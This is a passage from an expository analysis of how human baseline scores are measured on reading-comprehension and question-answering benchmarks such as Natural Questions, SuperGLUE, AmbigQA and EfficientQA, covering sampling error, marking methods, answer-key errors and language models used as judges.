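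- A "lesser estimate" is a held-out annotator score like SQuAD's, repeated for different choices of annotator to reduce chance variation.

The researchers settled for the lesser estimate because a large pool of annotators in each of 11 languages would have cost too much. People scored 79.9 F1 on passages and 70.1 on minimal answers. The comparison system, multilingual BERT, scored 63.1 and 50.5.

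Language experts checked annotations on 200 Finnish and Russian questions and judged 93% of the minimal answers correct. Under the lesser estimate, annotators' precision on minimal answers was only 61.8% in Finnish and 82.0% in Russian. People would therefore score much higher in a fair comparison, but systems would score higher too, since more of their answers would count as correct. The experts also found that "no answer" was right only 85% of the time, and in every other case the annotator had overlooked an answer.

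The lesser estimate also varies greatly between languages. People scored 93.3 on minimal answers in Telugu and 53.3 in Japanese. The system trailed people by 4 points in Arabic and by 31 in Bengali. The dataset's creators advise against comparing languages, because the questions, the annotators and the coverage of Wikipedia all differ. The overall gap of 19.6 points is an average across ten languages, excluding English.

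Under the lesser estimate, a person also has one fewer reference to match than a system does, and *TyDi QA* does not adjust for this the way Apel and colleagues did.

### Telling the system where the answer is

Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, studied which part of the task limited systems' performance. They gave ETC, a strong system, part of the answer key in advance. In one test they gave it the answer type (short answer, long answer only, or no answer), in another the correct paragraph, and in a third both.

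| Short answers on Natural Questions | F1 |
|---|---|
| ETC without help | 57.4 |
| Single annotator | 57.5 |
| ETC with the right paragraph | 62.4 |
| ETC with the right answer type | 62.5 |
| ETC with both | 68.3 |
| Super-annotator | 75.7 |

Without help, the system tied with a single annotator. With both pieces of information, it scored 10.8 points above the single annotator and 7.4 below the super-annotator. On long answers, the answer type alone raised ETC's score from 75.8 to 84.6, which is 2.6 points below the super-annotator. The system was therefore good at ranking paragraphs and much worse at deciding when to answer.

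Even when ETC was shown the right paragraph, which removed the hardest decisions, it scored 68.3 and so lost almost a third of the points. Some of that loss was probably due to wording, given how much people's short answers vary. The score is not evidence that ETC read better than an annotator, because no annotator got the same help, and people would probably have improved with it too.

Deciding whether a question has an answer is hard for people too. Asai and Choi found that two annotators of the same question agreed on whether it had an answer 78.9% of the time. With chance agreement at about 50%, that gives a kappa of roughly 0.58. The ETC model matched the answer key 82.5% of the time. A classifier that saw only the question matched it 72.7% of the time, because some searches are too vague to answer and others ask for "top 10" lists that rarely fit in one paragraph. A system can thus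 learn to predict a good part of the annotators' judgments without reading the article.

Asai and Choi also examined 450 Natural Questions items that every annotator had marked "no answer". In 8% of them, the page did contain an answer. ETC made mistakes on almost half of these items, and in some cases it found the correct answer but was marked wrong. More annotators would catch some of these annotation errors, but five people can agree on a wrong label.

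### From one annotator towards the pool

Systems outscored the single annotator within a year of the benchmark's release. *RikiNet* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2020) reports the first single model to do so on both tasks, submitted on 7 November 2019.

| | Date | Long F1 | Short F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best long-answer system in the original paper | 2019 | 55.0 | 31.5 |
| RikiNet, one model | November 2019 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
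| ReflectionNet, three models | May 2020 | 77.2 | 64.1 |
| Poolingformer, three models | 2021 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Single annotator | | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Super-annotator | | 87.2 | 75.7 |

RikiNet's leads of 0.9 and 0.4 points are too small to distinguish it from the single annotator. The systems' scores come from the 7,842 test questions, but the human scores come from the 25-person study, which had at most 302 questions, so their standard error is roughly 3 or 4 points. The later leads of about 6 points on each task are more convincing, though still less than two standard errors.

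*No Answer is Better Than Wrong Answer* (Wang, Shou and colleagues, 2020) describes how ReflectionNet improved its score. One model picks an answer, and a second estimates how likely that answer is to be right, without changing it. On the development set, this raised a single system's long-answer F1 from 73.0, just under the single annotator's score, to 75.9, which is above it, entirely through better decisions about when to answer.

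Some of that is reading skill, since the second model also sees the text, but some of it may be adjustment to annotators' habits, which the 0.31 threshold rewards. As Wang and colleagues explain, the official marking script also picks the confidence cut-off that gives the system its highest F1 on the questions it is marking, an advantage that a single annotator doesn't have.

*Poolingformer* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) also nearly closed the gap on *TyDi QA*, scoring 79.5 on passages and 67.7 on minimal answers in January 2021, compared with human scores of 79.9 and 70.1. Those human scores are the lower estimate of human performance, so the real gap was probably larger.

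Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 under the official Natural Questions rules. In December 2025, Google still gave the human upper bound as 87% and 76% on the dataset's page and said that matching it would need significant progress. Today's best models read far better than Poolingformer did, but the leaderboard's rules make it hard to enter them. Google requires entrants to upload the whole system, which excludes models that run only on their makers' servers. The system must also finish within 24 hours on two graphics processors of a 2017 design.

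Better reading might not be enough to beat the super-annotator. A system gets no credit for finding an answer the annotators missed, or for marking "lungs" when all five annotators marked something longer. A model that had never seen the annotators' training answers could read the page perfectly and still score below the super-annotator.

Researchers now mostly use the questions without the Wikipedia page, to test what a model remembers. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) describes the usual scoring for that version, which drops questions with answers longer than five tokens (words or parts of words) and counts a response as correct if it matches any one annotator's answer. In May 2026, the score-tracking site LLM Stats listed only seven models on Natural Questions, all small, and the highest score was 34.5%. That score can't be compared with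 the single annotator's 57.5 or the super-annotator's 75.7, because the annotators had the page in front of them.

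## SuperGLUE: human scores from small samples

The human scores for Natural Questions are based on at most 302 questions, and the human score for BoolQ, a reading task in the SuperGLUE suite, is based on 100. Systems eventually passed people on all three of SuperGLUE's reading tasks, but their lead on BoolQ is small enough to be due to chance. Their leads on the other two are larger but harder to interpret, because the researchers who tested people on those tasks used quite different methods.

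### One score for many tasks

GLUE and SuperGLUE each combine several language tasks into one score. GLUE came out in April 2018 with no human score. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019), Sam Bowman, a computational linguist at New York University, and one of his students added a human score in February 2019, after BERT unexpectedly scored 80.5. People scored 87.1, and a BERT-based system from Microsoft beat that within months.

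SuperGLUE kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, one of them in a new form, and added six others. Three of the new tasks test reading of a passage:

- BoolQ has yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph. One asks whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product, and the paragraph says that Coca-Cola bottles it.
- MultiRC has questions that need information from several sentences. Each comes with a list of possible answers, and the reader marks every one as true or false.
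- ReCoRD has news articles, each followed by a sentence with a name missing. One article reports a lawsuit claiming that Led Zeppelin took "Stairway to Heaven" from a song called "Taurus". The reader has to fill in which song sounds almost identical to it.

The overall score is the plain average of the eight task scores. If a task has two measures, *SuperGLUE* averages those first. For people, with the tasks in alphabetical order, this gives

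(89.0 + 97.4 + 100 + 66.9 + 91.5 + 93.6 + 80.0 + 100) / 8 = 89.8

The human score of 66.9 on MultiRC is the average of an F1 of 81.8 and the share of questions on which people got every option right, which was only 51.9%. Without MultiRC, the human average across the SuperGLUE tasks would be 93.1.

In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had scored 89.9, making it the first single model to pass the human score. A combination of several DeBERTa models scored 90.3. The company called this an important milestone but said the model was "by no means" at human level in understanding language. The single model led by 0.1 points, and it would have lost that lead if people had scored one point higher on MultiRC.

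| Task | People | Best system in 2019 | Best system by 2023 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 89.0 | 80.4 | 92.4 | +3.4 |
| MultiRC (F1) | 81.8 | 70.4 | 89.6 | +7.8 |
| ReCoRD (F1) | 91.7 | 74.8 | 96.4 | +4.7 |

Google's ST-MoE-32B has the top BoolQ and MultiRC scores in this table, and Microsoft's Turing NLR v5 has the top ReCoRD score. Current systems are far more capable than either model.

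### How people took the test

SuperGLUE measured its own human score for BoolQ, using Amazon Mechanical Turk workers paid an average of $23.75 an hour. The workers first answered up to 30 practice questions, checking each answer against the stored one. To continue, they had to complete at least five questions and score at or above the median of everyone in training, which excluded up to half. Five of the remaining workers then answered each of 100 randomly chosen test questions, and the majority answer counted.

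For MultiRC and ReCoRD, SuperGLUE reused the human scores from the original papers. In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) had four native English speakers answer MultiRC questions and averaged their decisions on each option, which is close to taking a vote.

The human score of 91.7 on ReCoRD comes from questions that other people had already answered correctly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *ReCoRD*, generated 770,000 questions automatically and threw out the 68% that a strong reading system could answer. Workers got about half of the remaining 244,000 right. For the development and test sets, Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that two workers had both answered correctly, then had a third worker answer each one to get the human score.

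This selection widened the original gap by lowering machine scores and raising human ones. The test contained only questions that a machine had missed and two people had answered correctly, so it is not surprising that the best system in 2018 scored 46.7, 45 points behind people. The filter for human answers probably removed many faulty questions, but like the answer check that Sugawara and colleagues used, it also favoured people by removing fair questions that readers find hard.

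### Why the GLUE score was "conservative"

SuperGLUE's training round follows the method Nangia and Bowman used for GLUE. They called their human score of 87.1 a conservative estimate because their workers were non-experts with only 20 practice examples per task. Workers needed only 65% to qualify, which wasn't a serious filter because they could change their answers after seeing the correct ones.

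They had some evidence that better-prepared people would do better. On a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical, their workers scored 66.4 on a correlation measure, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3.

They also trained BERT on fewer examples. On the task of judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT scored 89.3% after training on 364,000 examples, compared with 80.4% for people. With 1,000 examples it scored 77.8%, slightly below people. This is further evidence that BERT owed much of its lead on that task to learning the labelling conventions. BoolQ's 9,427 training questions gave systems a similar advantage over workers who had seen at most 30.

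### A hundred questions

A score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.1 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 95%. The best system's score of 92.4% is well inside that range. The system answered all 3,245 test questions, so its own standard error is only about 0.5 points, and nearly all the uncertainty in the gap comes from the human score. The system's lead of 3.4 points is about 1.1 standard errors. To show that a lead of this size was more than chance, the researchers would have needed human answers to roughly 370 questions.

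The overall score has the same problem. The standard errors of the human scores are about 3.1 points on BoolQ, 2.0, 1.1 and 2.3 on three tasks that do not test passage reading, and 0.3 on ReCoRD. For an average of eight tasks, these combine to

sqrt(3.1² + 2.0² + 1.1² + 2.3² + 0.3²) / 8 = 0.56

This is an underestimate because it leaves out MultiRC and treats the two perfect human scores as exact, but it is still more than five times DeBERTa's lead of 0.1 points.

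For ReCoRD, by contrast, people answered all 10,000 test questions. The standard error of the 4.7-point gap is about 0.3 points, so sampling error can't explain the machine's lead.

### The critique

Declerck and colleagues argue that several features of SuperGLUE "limit human performance while facilitating systems". Their descriptions of what was done are mostly fair, but not all of the features they criticize favor systems over humans.

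They call the use of different test items for people and machines the most glaring problem, with BoolQ as the worst case because people answered only 3% of the test set. But those 100 questions were a random sample, so the small number makes the human score imprecise without biasing it. The same imprecision affects one of their own judgements. They set ChatGPT aside as "still far from human-level", citing among other results its 86.8% on BoolQ. That is only 2.2 points below the human score, well within the sampling error, although ChatGPT was much further behind on some other tasks.

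They also list MultiRC, apparently by mistake, as a task where people answered the whole test set of 166 items. *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) counts 332 documents and 3,788 questions in the full MultiRC test set, so SuperGLUE's 166 must be paragraphs, with about 1,800 questions in total. According to a note in *SuperGLUE*, the human results come from only a subset of its test set. The objection about different items therefore applies to MultiRC too.

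Their objection to the mixture of scoring rules is stronger. BoolQ uses a vote of five trained workers, ReCoRD a single worker, and the word-sense task the average of several individuals. The overall 89.8 therefore mixes the scores of groups and individuals. The choice of rule matters a lot. If the BoolQ workers made their mistakes independently, a vote that is right 89% of the time would need individuals who are right only 74% of the time. Real workers share some mistakes, so a typical individual probably scored between 74% and 89%. The SuperGLUE paper doesn't report that individual score.

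Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on BoolQ, and the MultiRC paper gives no rate. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may be one reason people trailed on ReCoRD. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues asked workers to spend at least 30 seconds on a question, which earns three cents at that rate, and blocked only those who scored below 20%. But nobody gave the same questions to well-paid and badly paid workers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

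Low pay tends to lower human scores, and voting tends to raise them. Low pay probably lowered the ReCoRD score, and because only one worker answered each question, there was no vote to correct careless answers. If mistakes were independent, five such workers voting would score over 99%, well above the best system. The real gain would be smaller, because Zhang and colleagues found that people who missed a question had usually narrowed the choice down but could not settle on one name, often because two fitted equally well, and voting doesn't help much with that. On BoolQ, by contrast, good pay, the vote and the median bar all raised the human score.

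### Faulty answers and the MultiRC error rate

Some of the stored answers are wrong. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The paragraph calls shower gel an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the stored answer is yes. In MultiRC, a question about what changes an object's motion has "Mass of the object" marked true and "The object's mass" marked false.

Declerck and colleagues picked such examples by hand, so the examples show that errors exist but not how common they are. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) measured a rate in *BoolQ*, where three of them relabelled 110 randomly chosen questions and agreed with the stored answers on 90%. Of the eleven disagreements, five were clear annotator errors and six were debatable.

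By these figures, a reader who always gave the researchers' answers would score only about 90% on BoolQ, so the crowd workers' 89% may be close to the best that careful reading can achieve. The system's 92.4% is higher, but the 90% estimate comes from only 110 questions. The true ceiling could be as high as 96%, in which case the system's score needs no explanation. Otherwise, the system must sometimes have agreed with stored answers that the researchers rejected.

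Errors in the answer key lower human and machine scores equally unless the machine can predict them. Declerck and colleagues argue that it sometimes can, because systems pick up patterns shared by the training and test questions. Quanta Magazine describes a clear case of a system using such patterns on a different test, in which the reader chooses the unstated assumption behind an argument. BERT scored 77, against 80 for people without practice. When researchers removed superficial patterns, such as the word "not" appearing more often in correct answers, its score fell to 53, about what guessing would give.

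On MultiRC, Declerck and colleagues suggest that unknown pay might explain an "18.2% human error rate". They got this by subtracting 81.8 from 100, but 81.8 is an F1 score, which balances precision and recall on the options marked true. The real error rate has to be worked out. Marking every option true scores an F1 of 61.1, which means that about 44% of the options are true:

2 × 0.44 / (1 + 0.44) = 0.611

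If people wrongly accepted as many options as they wrongly rejected, precision and recall are both 81.8%. People then missed 18.2% of the true options, which is 8% of all options, and wrongly accepted another 8%, for an error rate of about 16%. Depending on how the mistakes divide between the two kinds, the error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 20%, so 18.2% is a rough estimate that isn't misleading.

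People's mistakes must have been concentrated in certain questions, because their exact match score was 51.9%. A MultiRC question has 5.4 options on average, and a reader with an 84% chance of getting each option right, independently of the others, would get a whole question right only about 39% of the time. Contradictory labels like the ones for mass would produce this pattern, but so would hard questions.

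The last complaint is that the reports give too little information about the annotators and their instructions. This is true of MultiRC, whose paper gives little beyond the number of workers and their native language. It is less true of BoolQ, because *SuperGLUE* prints the workers' instructions in full. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that the systems were superhuman, but say they can't claim the opposite either.

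### What a rough human score is good for

SuperGLUE used human scores to choose its tasks. From about 30 proposals, it dropped tasks where BERT already scored close to or above humans. On one paraphrase task, BERT scored 91.9% and the human workers 84%. SuperGLUE acknowledged that its human scores were conservative. A score that was too low might have led it to drop a task that still had some room for improvement, but that is a fairly minor mistake when there are other tasks to choose from.

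A hundred questions were enough to show that systems had room to improve in 2019, when the best BoolQ system trailed people by 8.6 points, or 2.7 standard errors. Using the same rough score to decide who was ahead became a problem once systems drew level with people. Even then, the score was a useful warning that the test would soon stop separating the best systems. In 2023, the human baseline ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's.

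CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, describes SuperGLUE as effectively retired since late 2022. One proposed replacement was Dynabench, where people write questions that fool current models, so the test gets harder as models improve. Declerck and colleagues note that most of its tasks had no human score, and that questions written against one model may overstate that model's particular weaknesses. ReCoRD's filter had the second drawback too. Developers of large language models mostly moved to broad exam collections such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), which test knowledge much more than reading comprehension.

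## Open questions and free answers: when a correct answer is marked wrong

BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes/no task, is easy to mark by checking each answer against the key. Marking is much harder when a system must write its own answer, or find a text before reading it, because the reference answers include only some of the correct ones. Both people and machines then lose points for correct answers. Each side's losses depend on how closely its wording resembles the references, so a different marking method can change the human-machine gap a great deal.

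### DuReader: people in the fifties

*DuReader* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2017) is a Chinese benchmark built from 200,000 questions that people had typed into the search engine Baidu. Crowd workers read up to five whole documents for each question and wrote answers in their own words, averaging about 70 words. For the question of whether wisdom teeth have to come out, one stored answer is yes, because they are hard to clean, and another is that it depends on whether they cause trouble.

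A new annotator answered the test questions, and the researchers compared the first answer to each with the stored answers. The human scores were 56.1 on BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four characters, and 57.4 on ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of characters that both answers contain in the same order.

Experts who reviewed the workers' answers judged about 90% of them correct, so these scores don't mean that people got nearly half the questions wrong. Two people who summarise the same pages correctly will choose different words, and the overlap measures count the difference as error, so even a reader who understood everything might not score much above 57.

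Word overlap can also reward wrong answers. He et al. point out that "You can do it" and "You can't do it" get high agreement scores although they contradict each other. For yes/no questions, they therefore had systems label each answer "yes", "no" or "depends", and compared the answer only with references that had the same label.

The better of their two systems scored 39.2 on ROUGE-L, 18 points behind people. A team in the accompanying competition soon reached 51.2, narrowing the gap to 6 points. The first gap was too large for wording alone to explain, but much of the second could come from differences in wording between the team's system and the annotators.

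### Questions with several right answers

A correct answer can be marked wrong because of its wording, but also because many questions have more than one correct answer. In the open version of Natural Questions, systems don't get the Wikipedia page that came with each question, and that page often settled what the question meant. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) gives the example of a search for the year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The answer key has 1960 and 1980, which are right for the men's ice hockey team, but the women's team won in 1998 and 2018.

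For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of these questions. They found several answers for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. For instance, the first Harry Potter film came out on 4 November 2001 if the question refers to the London premiere, and on 16 November if it refers to the general release. In a sample of 100 items, the most common cause of ambiguity (39%) was which event the question referred to. In 13%, the answer depended on when someone asked the question.

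The test figures allow a rough estimate of the cost to a reader. Of the test questions, 44% have one answer, 24% have two, 16% have three and 16% have four or more. Suppose a reader knows all the answers but picks one at random, and the key contains only one. The reader's expected score is at most

0.44 + 0.24/2 + 0.16/3 + 0.16/4 = 0.653

or about 65%. The real loss is probably smaller, since test questions have up to five annotators and some readings are much more natural than others. But those annotators often disagree, and Min and colleagues found that any two of them gave the same answer only 49.2% of the time.

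A longer answer key would not always solve this. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes questions with incompatible readings from questions that have one reading and many compatible answers. A request for an example of a government monopoly has one reading, so it could be marked against a complete list of monopolies. The Harry Potter question has incompatible readings, so somebody has to decide whether the premiere counts. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that recent models generally do better on AmbigQA's unambiguous questions than on its ambiguous ones, whether or not they get text to read.

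### ASQA: two human scores under different conditions

Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, asked for a single long answer that covers every reading of an ambiguous question. Their dataset has 6,316 questions from AmbigQA, with answers of about 65 words. To check an answer, a question-answering model trained on SQuAD 2.0 reads it and tries to answer each specific version of the question. The model's average token F1 is called Disambig-F1. The overall score combines this with ROUGE-L:

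DR = sqrt(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

Stelmakh and colleagues published two human scores, which they treat as an upper bound and a conservative lower bound on human performance. For the upper bound, trained annotators had a list of the question's possible readings, the short answer to each, and relevant Wikipedia passages. For the lower bound, annotators without special training got only the question and had to search for themselves.

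| Who answered | Material supplied | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Readings, answers and passages | 77.4 | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| T5 (a Google language model) | The same, plus an annotator's extra passages | 59.2 | 46.6 | 52.5 |
| People | Question only | 39.0 | 45.8 | 42.3 |
| T5 with a search system | Question only | 26.4 | 43.0 | 33.7 |

The best system that did its own searching scored 28.1 points below the upper bound and 8.6 below the lower one. The 28-point gap mostly reflects the difference in material, since the annotators who set the upper bound started with the answers in front of them. When people and T5 had roughly the same material, T5 trailed by about 9 points, whether they had a lot of material or very little.

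The automatic reader also limits the upper bound. In a sample of 45 questions, human judges found that the well-supplied annotators' answers covered 94.3% of the specific questions, while their Disambig-F1 on the development set was 77.4.

### EfficientQA: human judges and human players

In 2020 the EfficientQA competition compared automatic marking with human marking on new questions of the Natural Questions type (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*). Each system had to contain all the knowledge it used, as stored text or in the parameters of a neural network. One track had no size limit, two had limits of 6 GiB and 500 MiB, and the fourth was for the smallest system to reach 25% accuracy. Eighteen teams made 39 submissions.

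The leaderboard scored answers by exact match against up to five reference answers. Afterwards, three people rated each answer from the top systems as definitely correct, possibly correct (right under some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect. An answer counted as correct if at least two of the three raters judged it correct.

| System | Size limit | Exact match | Definitely correct | Definitely or possibly correct |
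|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft UnitedQA | None | 54.0 | 65.8 | 78.1 |
| Facebook Hybrid | None | 53.9 | 67.4 | 79.9 |
| UCLNLP-FB | 500 MiB | 33.4 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| NAVER RDR | 500 MiB | 32.1 | 42.2 | 55.0 |

Human marking reversed the order of both pairs. The researchers examined 50 questions where exact match had marked a definitely correct answer wrong. In 60% of them, the answer meant the same as the reference, such as "around 930 BCE" for "about 930 BCE".

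The last column is less reliable than the one before it. Two raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct (kappa 0.71), but 61.3% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous (kappa 0.23). The low agreement on ambiguity also casts some doubt on AmbigQA's finding that half the questions are ambiguous, since workers who are told to look for extra readings may find some that most people would ignore.

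The organisers also recruited five teams of trivia enthusiasts, with up to eight players each, to compare the systems with skilled people. The teams first played against baseline systems, and only two won. The best team, which included professors and trivia champions, then played the winning systems on fifty questions.

Each question had up to three rounds. In the first, one player answered from memory against a 500 MiB system. If neither side was right, the team discussed the question for thirty seconds and faced a 6 GiB system. In the third round, the team could also see snippets of search results, and its opponent had no size limit. The people did clearly better in the first round, and the systems did slightly better in the second. Only four questions reached the third round. The people answered one of them correctly, by going through the Ethiopian cities they knew, and the systems answered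 none.

This was a fairer contest than scoring a crowd worker against an answer key, because the organisers left out questions that were too ambiguous or depended on the date, and a human judge researched the answers. But it involved only one strong team and fifty questions, with less sport and popular culture than in people's actual searches. Some ambiguity also remained. When asked who said "I'll make mincemeat out of you", the team looked for the phrase's originator, while the answer key listed a cartoon character, Klondike Kat.

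### Marking as quiz organisers do

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger had made the case for this kind of contest a year earlier, arguing that a benchmark with a leaderboard is already a trivia tournament and that its organisers could learn from people who run tournaments well. Quiz writers state how specific an answer must be, for example "month and year required". They list which variants to accept and reject, and players can protest a ruling. When a *Jeopardy!* contestant gave "endoscope" for a fibre-optic instrument that surgeons use, a panel of judges accepted it, although it was a more general term than the writers had expected.

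To show what benchmarks lose without such a process, they compared two strong SQuAD systems, XLNet and XLNet-123, which were almost four F1 points apart on the development set. They read 100 of the questions on which XLNet-123 scored higher. In 56% the two answers were essentially identical, in 7% the answer key lacked a correct alternative, and in 5% the question was bad, so about two-thirds of the wins were spurious.

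One proposal is to hold a new, smaller test every year. All the systems would enter at once, and the organisers would publish the questions and answers so that developers could protest before scores were calculated. Benchmark makers would also choose better human opponents than distracted crowd workers.

One objection is that real users ask unclear questions, which a useful system has to handle. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept this, but would reward systems for recognising an ambiguity rather than for happening to guess the interpretation in the answer key. That seems right, though it makes marking more expensive. A yearly contest would also be little use to developers who need a score every day, and Boyd-Graber and Börschinger still recommend automatic measures for that.

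### Chatbots that answered in sentences

Systems trained on a benchmark learn to answer in its style, usually in two or three words, while chatbots often write a full sentence. If the reference is "1995" and the answer is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", exact match is 0. Not counting "the", the answer has seven words, one of which is in the reference, so precision is 1/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.25.

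Marking correct answers wrong distorted the first comparisons between chatbots and specialised systems. *ChatGPT: Jack of all trades, master of none* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 25 language tasks, including SQuAD 2.0, and found it behind the best existing system on every one. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023), one model scored 66.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 with instructions alone and 88.2 when the prompt included one worked example. The example shrank the gap to the leaderboard's human score of 91.2 from 24 points to 3. One example can hardly teach a model to read, so most of the improvement probably came from showing the model what an answer should look like.

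Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured the effect by marking answers by hand. They ran 12 systems on 301 questions from the open version of Natural Questions, which produced 1,490 different answers. Two of the researchers, who could use a search engine, judged each answer without knowing which system it came from. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, and a third person decided those cases.

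With no examples in its prompt, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% when people marked its answers by hand. With 64 examples, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by hand. The examples nearly tripled the exact-match score but raised the hand-marked score by only 4.4 points, which could be chance in a sample of 301. Across all 12 systems, hand marking raised accuracy by 24 points on average. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, half meant the same as a reference answer, and another fifth were answers to questions with a list of possible answers.

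Exact match also understated the scores of earlier systems, though by less. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, checked 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Their corrected score was 57.8, while their best exact-match score on these questions was 35.2. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that human marking raised one system's score from 59.2 to 68.9 and changed the ranking of systems.

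### Language models as markers

Marking by hand is slow, so researchers now often give a language model the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and ask whether the system's answer is correct. Kamalloo and colleagues tried an early version of this method. The table compares EMDR², which looks up passages and gives short answers, with InstructGPT prompted without examples.

| Marker | InstructGPT | EMDR² | Difference |
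|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6 | 53.2 | −40.6 |
| BEM, a small model trained to compare answers | 63.5 | 64.5 | −1.0 |
| InstructGPT as judge | 77.1 | 68.4 | +8.7 |
| People | 71.4 | 73.1 | −1.7 |

The InstructGPT judge accepted too many of its own long answers and rejected too many answers from EMDR². It accepted 30 long answers containing claims that the human judges could not support, while GPT-4 accepted 9 of these. The researchers concluded that there was "no substitute for human evaluation", which was reasonable in 2023.

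Later evidence on language models as judges is more favourable. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with people on 1,288 answers from four reading benchmarks, including HotpotQA and Quoref. The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had a correlation of 0.85 with human verdicts, compared with 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. The paper found no sign that judges favoured their own answers. But the judges did worse on some kinds of answer, such as job titles. They also differed from each other. On Quoref, the same answers from a small Mistral model scored 57.9%, 65.6% or 80.5% depending on which of three models marked them.

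Ho and colleagues had also dropped 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was wrong. A judge that grades against the reference would mark correct answers to such questions wrong, so its agreement with people on the full benchmarks is probably below 0.85.

Correlation can also fail to reveal that a judge is consistently too harsh, because its scores still rise and fall with the human ones. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) therefore measured agreement as well in *Judge's Verdict*. Three experts rated each of 1,994 answers, including some to SQuAD 2.0 questions, as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801. Of 54 model judges, 23 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and four agreed with them more closely, with kappas of up to 0.813.

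Han and colleagues were unsure whether these four judges were more reliable than people or were oversimplifying hard cases. Consistency alone could explain the result, because a judge that always gives the most common verdict has the same advantage as a system that always picks SQuAD's most popular answer boundary.

*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, found similar agreement between a model judge and people on newer models. They agreed on 92.8% of 3,313 list items from three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (kappa 0.793). The judge was slightly stricter than people with all three models, so using it would hardly change their order. But disagreement on about one item in fourteen matters when two scores are a point or two apart.

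### The same answers, different gaps

ASQA shows how much the scoring method alone can change the gap between people and machines, because Stelmakh and colleagues scored both in several ways. The table compares T5 and its search system with people who were given only the question. Human judges rated answers to 45 questions, and the automatic measures cover more.

| Marker | People | T5 with search | Gap |
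|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 45.8 | 43.0 | −2.8 |
| Disambig-F1 | 39.0 | 26.4 | −12.6 |
| Human judges: readings covered | 52.7 | 28.0 | −24.7 |
| Human judges: comparisons won | 74.4 | 36.7 | −37.7 |

The system scored almost as high as people on word overlap (ROUGE-L), but human judges preferred the people's answers about twice as often. The last row shows how often an answer beat a rival, so its gap is on a different scale from the others, but ROUGE-L clearly did not capture most of the difference in quality.

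The gap can also mislead when researchers replace exact match with a better marking method for the machine but not for people. On SQuAD 1.1, people score 82.3 on exact match, but only about 4% of their answers seem to share no words with a reference, so a sensible judge might accept up to 96%. If the judge accepted 93% of a chatbot's answers, the chatbot would look almost 11 points ahead of the published human score, when it could be 3 points behind people marked the same way.

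## Single sentences: human scores with and without rereading

A human baseline also depends on whether people can look back at the text once they know the question. Two teams gave people the same 40 questions about very short texts. People who could reread the text scored 85% in one study and 90% in the other, compared with 73% for people who couldn't. GPT-4 and Falcon, two language models from 2023, scored higher than the people who couldn't reread and lower than those who could.

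### Forty questions with the text in view

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) wanted questions that any reader would find easy. Each text has one or two sentences with common verbs, three or five people's names, and no pronouns or negation. One text is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly". The question is whether Molly was kissed, and the answer counted as correct is no. The answer is yes for half of the 40 questions, so guessing scores 50% on average.

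Four hundred people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, each answered 20 questions three times, with the text and the question on the same screen. Seven models, including GPT-4, Falcon, Llama 2 and Google's Bard and Gemini, answered all 40 questions six times, three with no length limit and three with an instruction to use one word.

People averaged 90%. GPT-4 scored 83% across both formats, Falcon and Llama 2 scored 66%, and the seven models together did no better than chance. The models also changed their answers more often than people did when asked the same question again. Dentella and colleagues concluded that current models "fall short of understanding language in a way that matches humans". They suggested that models lack an operation for combining the meanings of words according to grammar.

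They also compared the best model with the best people. GPT-4 made mistakes and 51 of the 400 people made none, which they took as further evidence that people were ahead. This comparison favours people, because each person gave 60 replies and GPT-4 gave 240. Someone with a 1% chance of getting each reply wrong has a 55% chance of giving 60 replies without a mistake, but only a 9% chance of giving 240.

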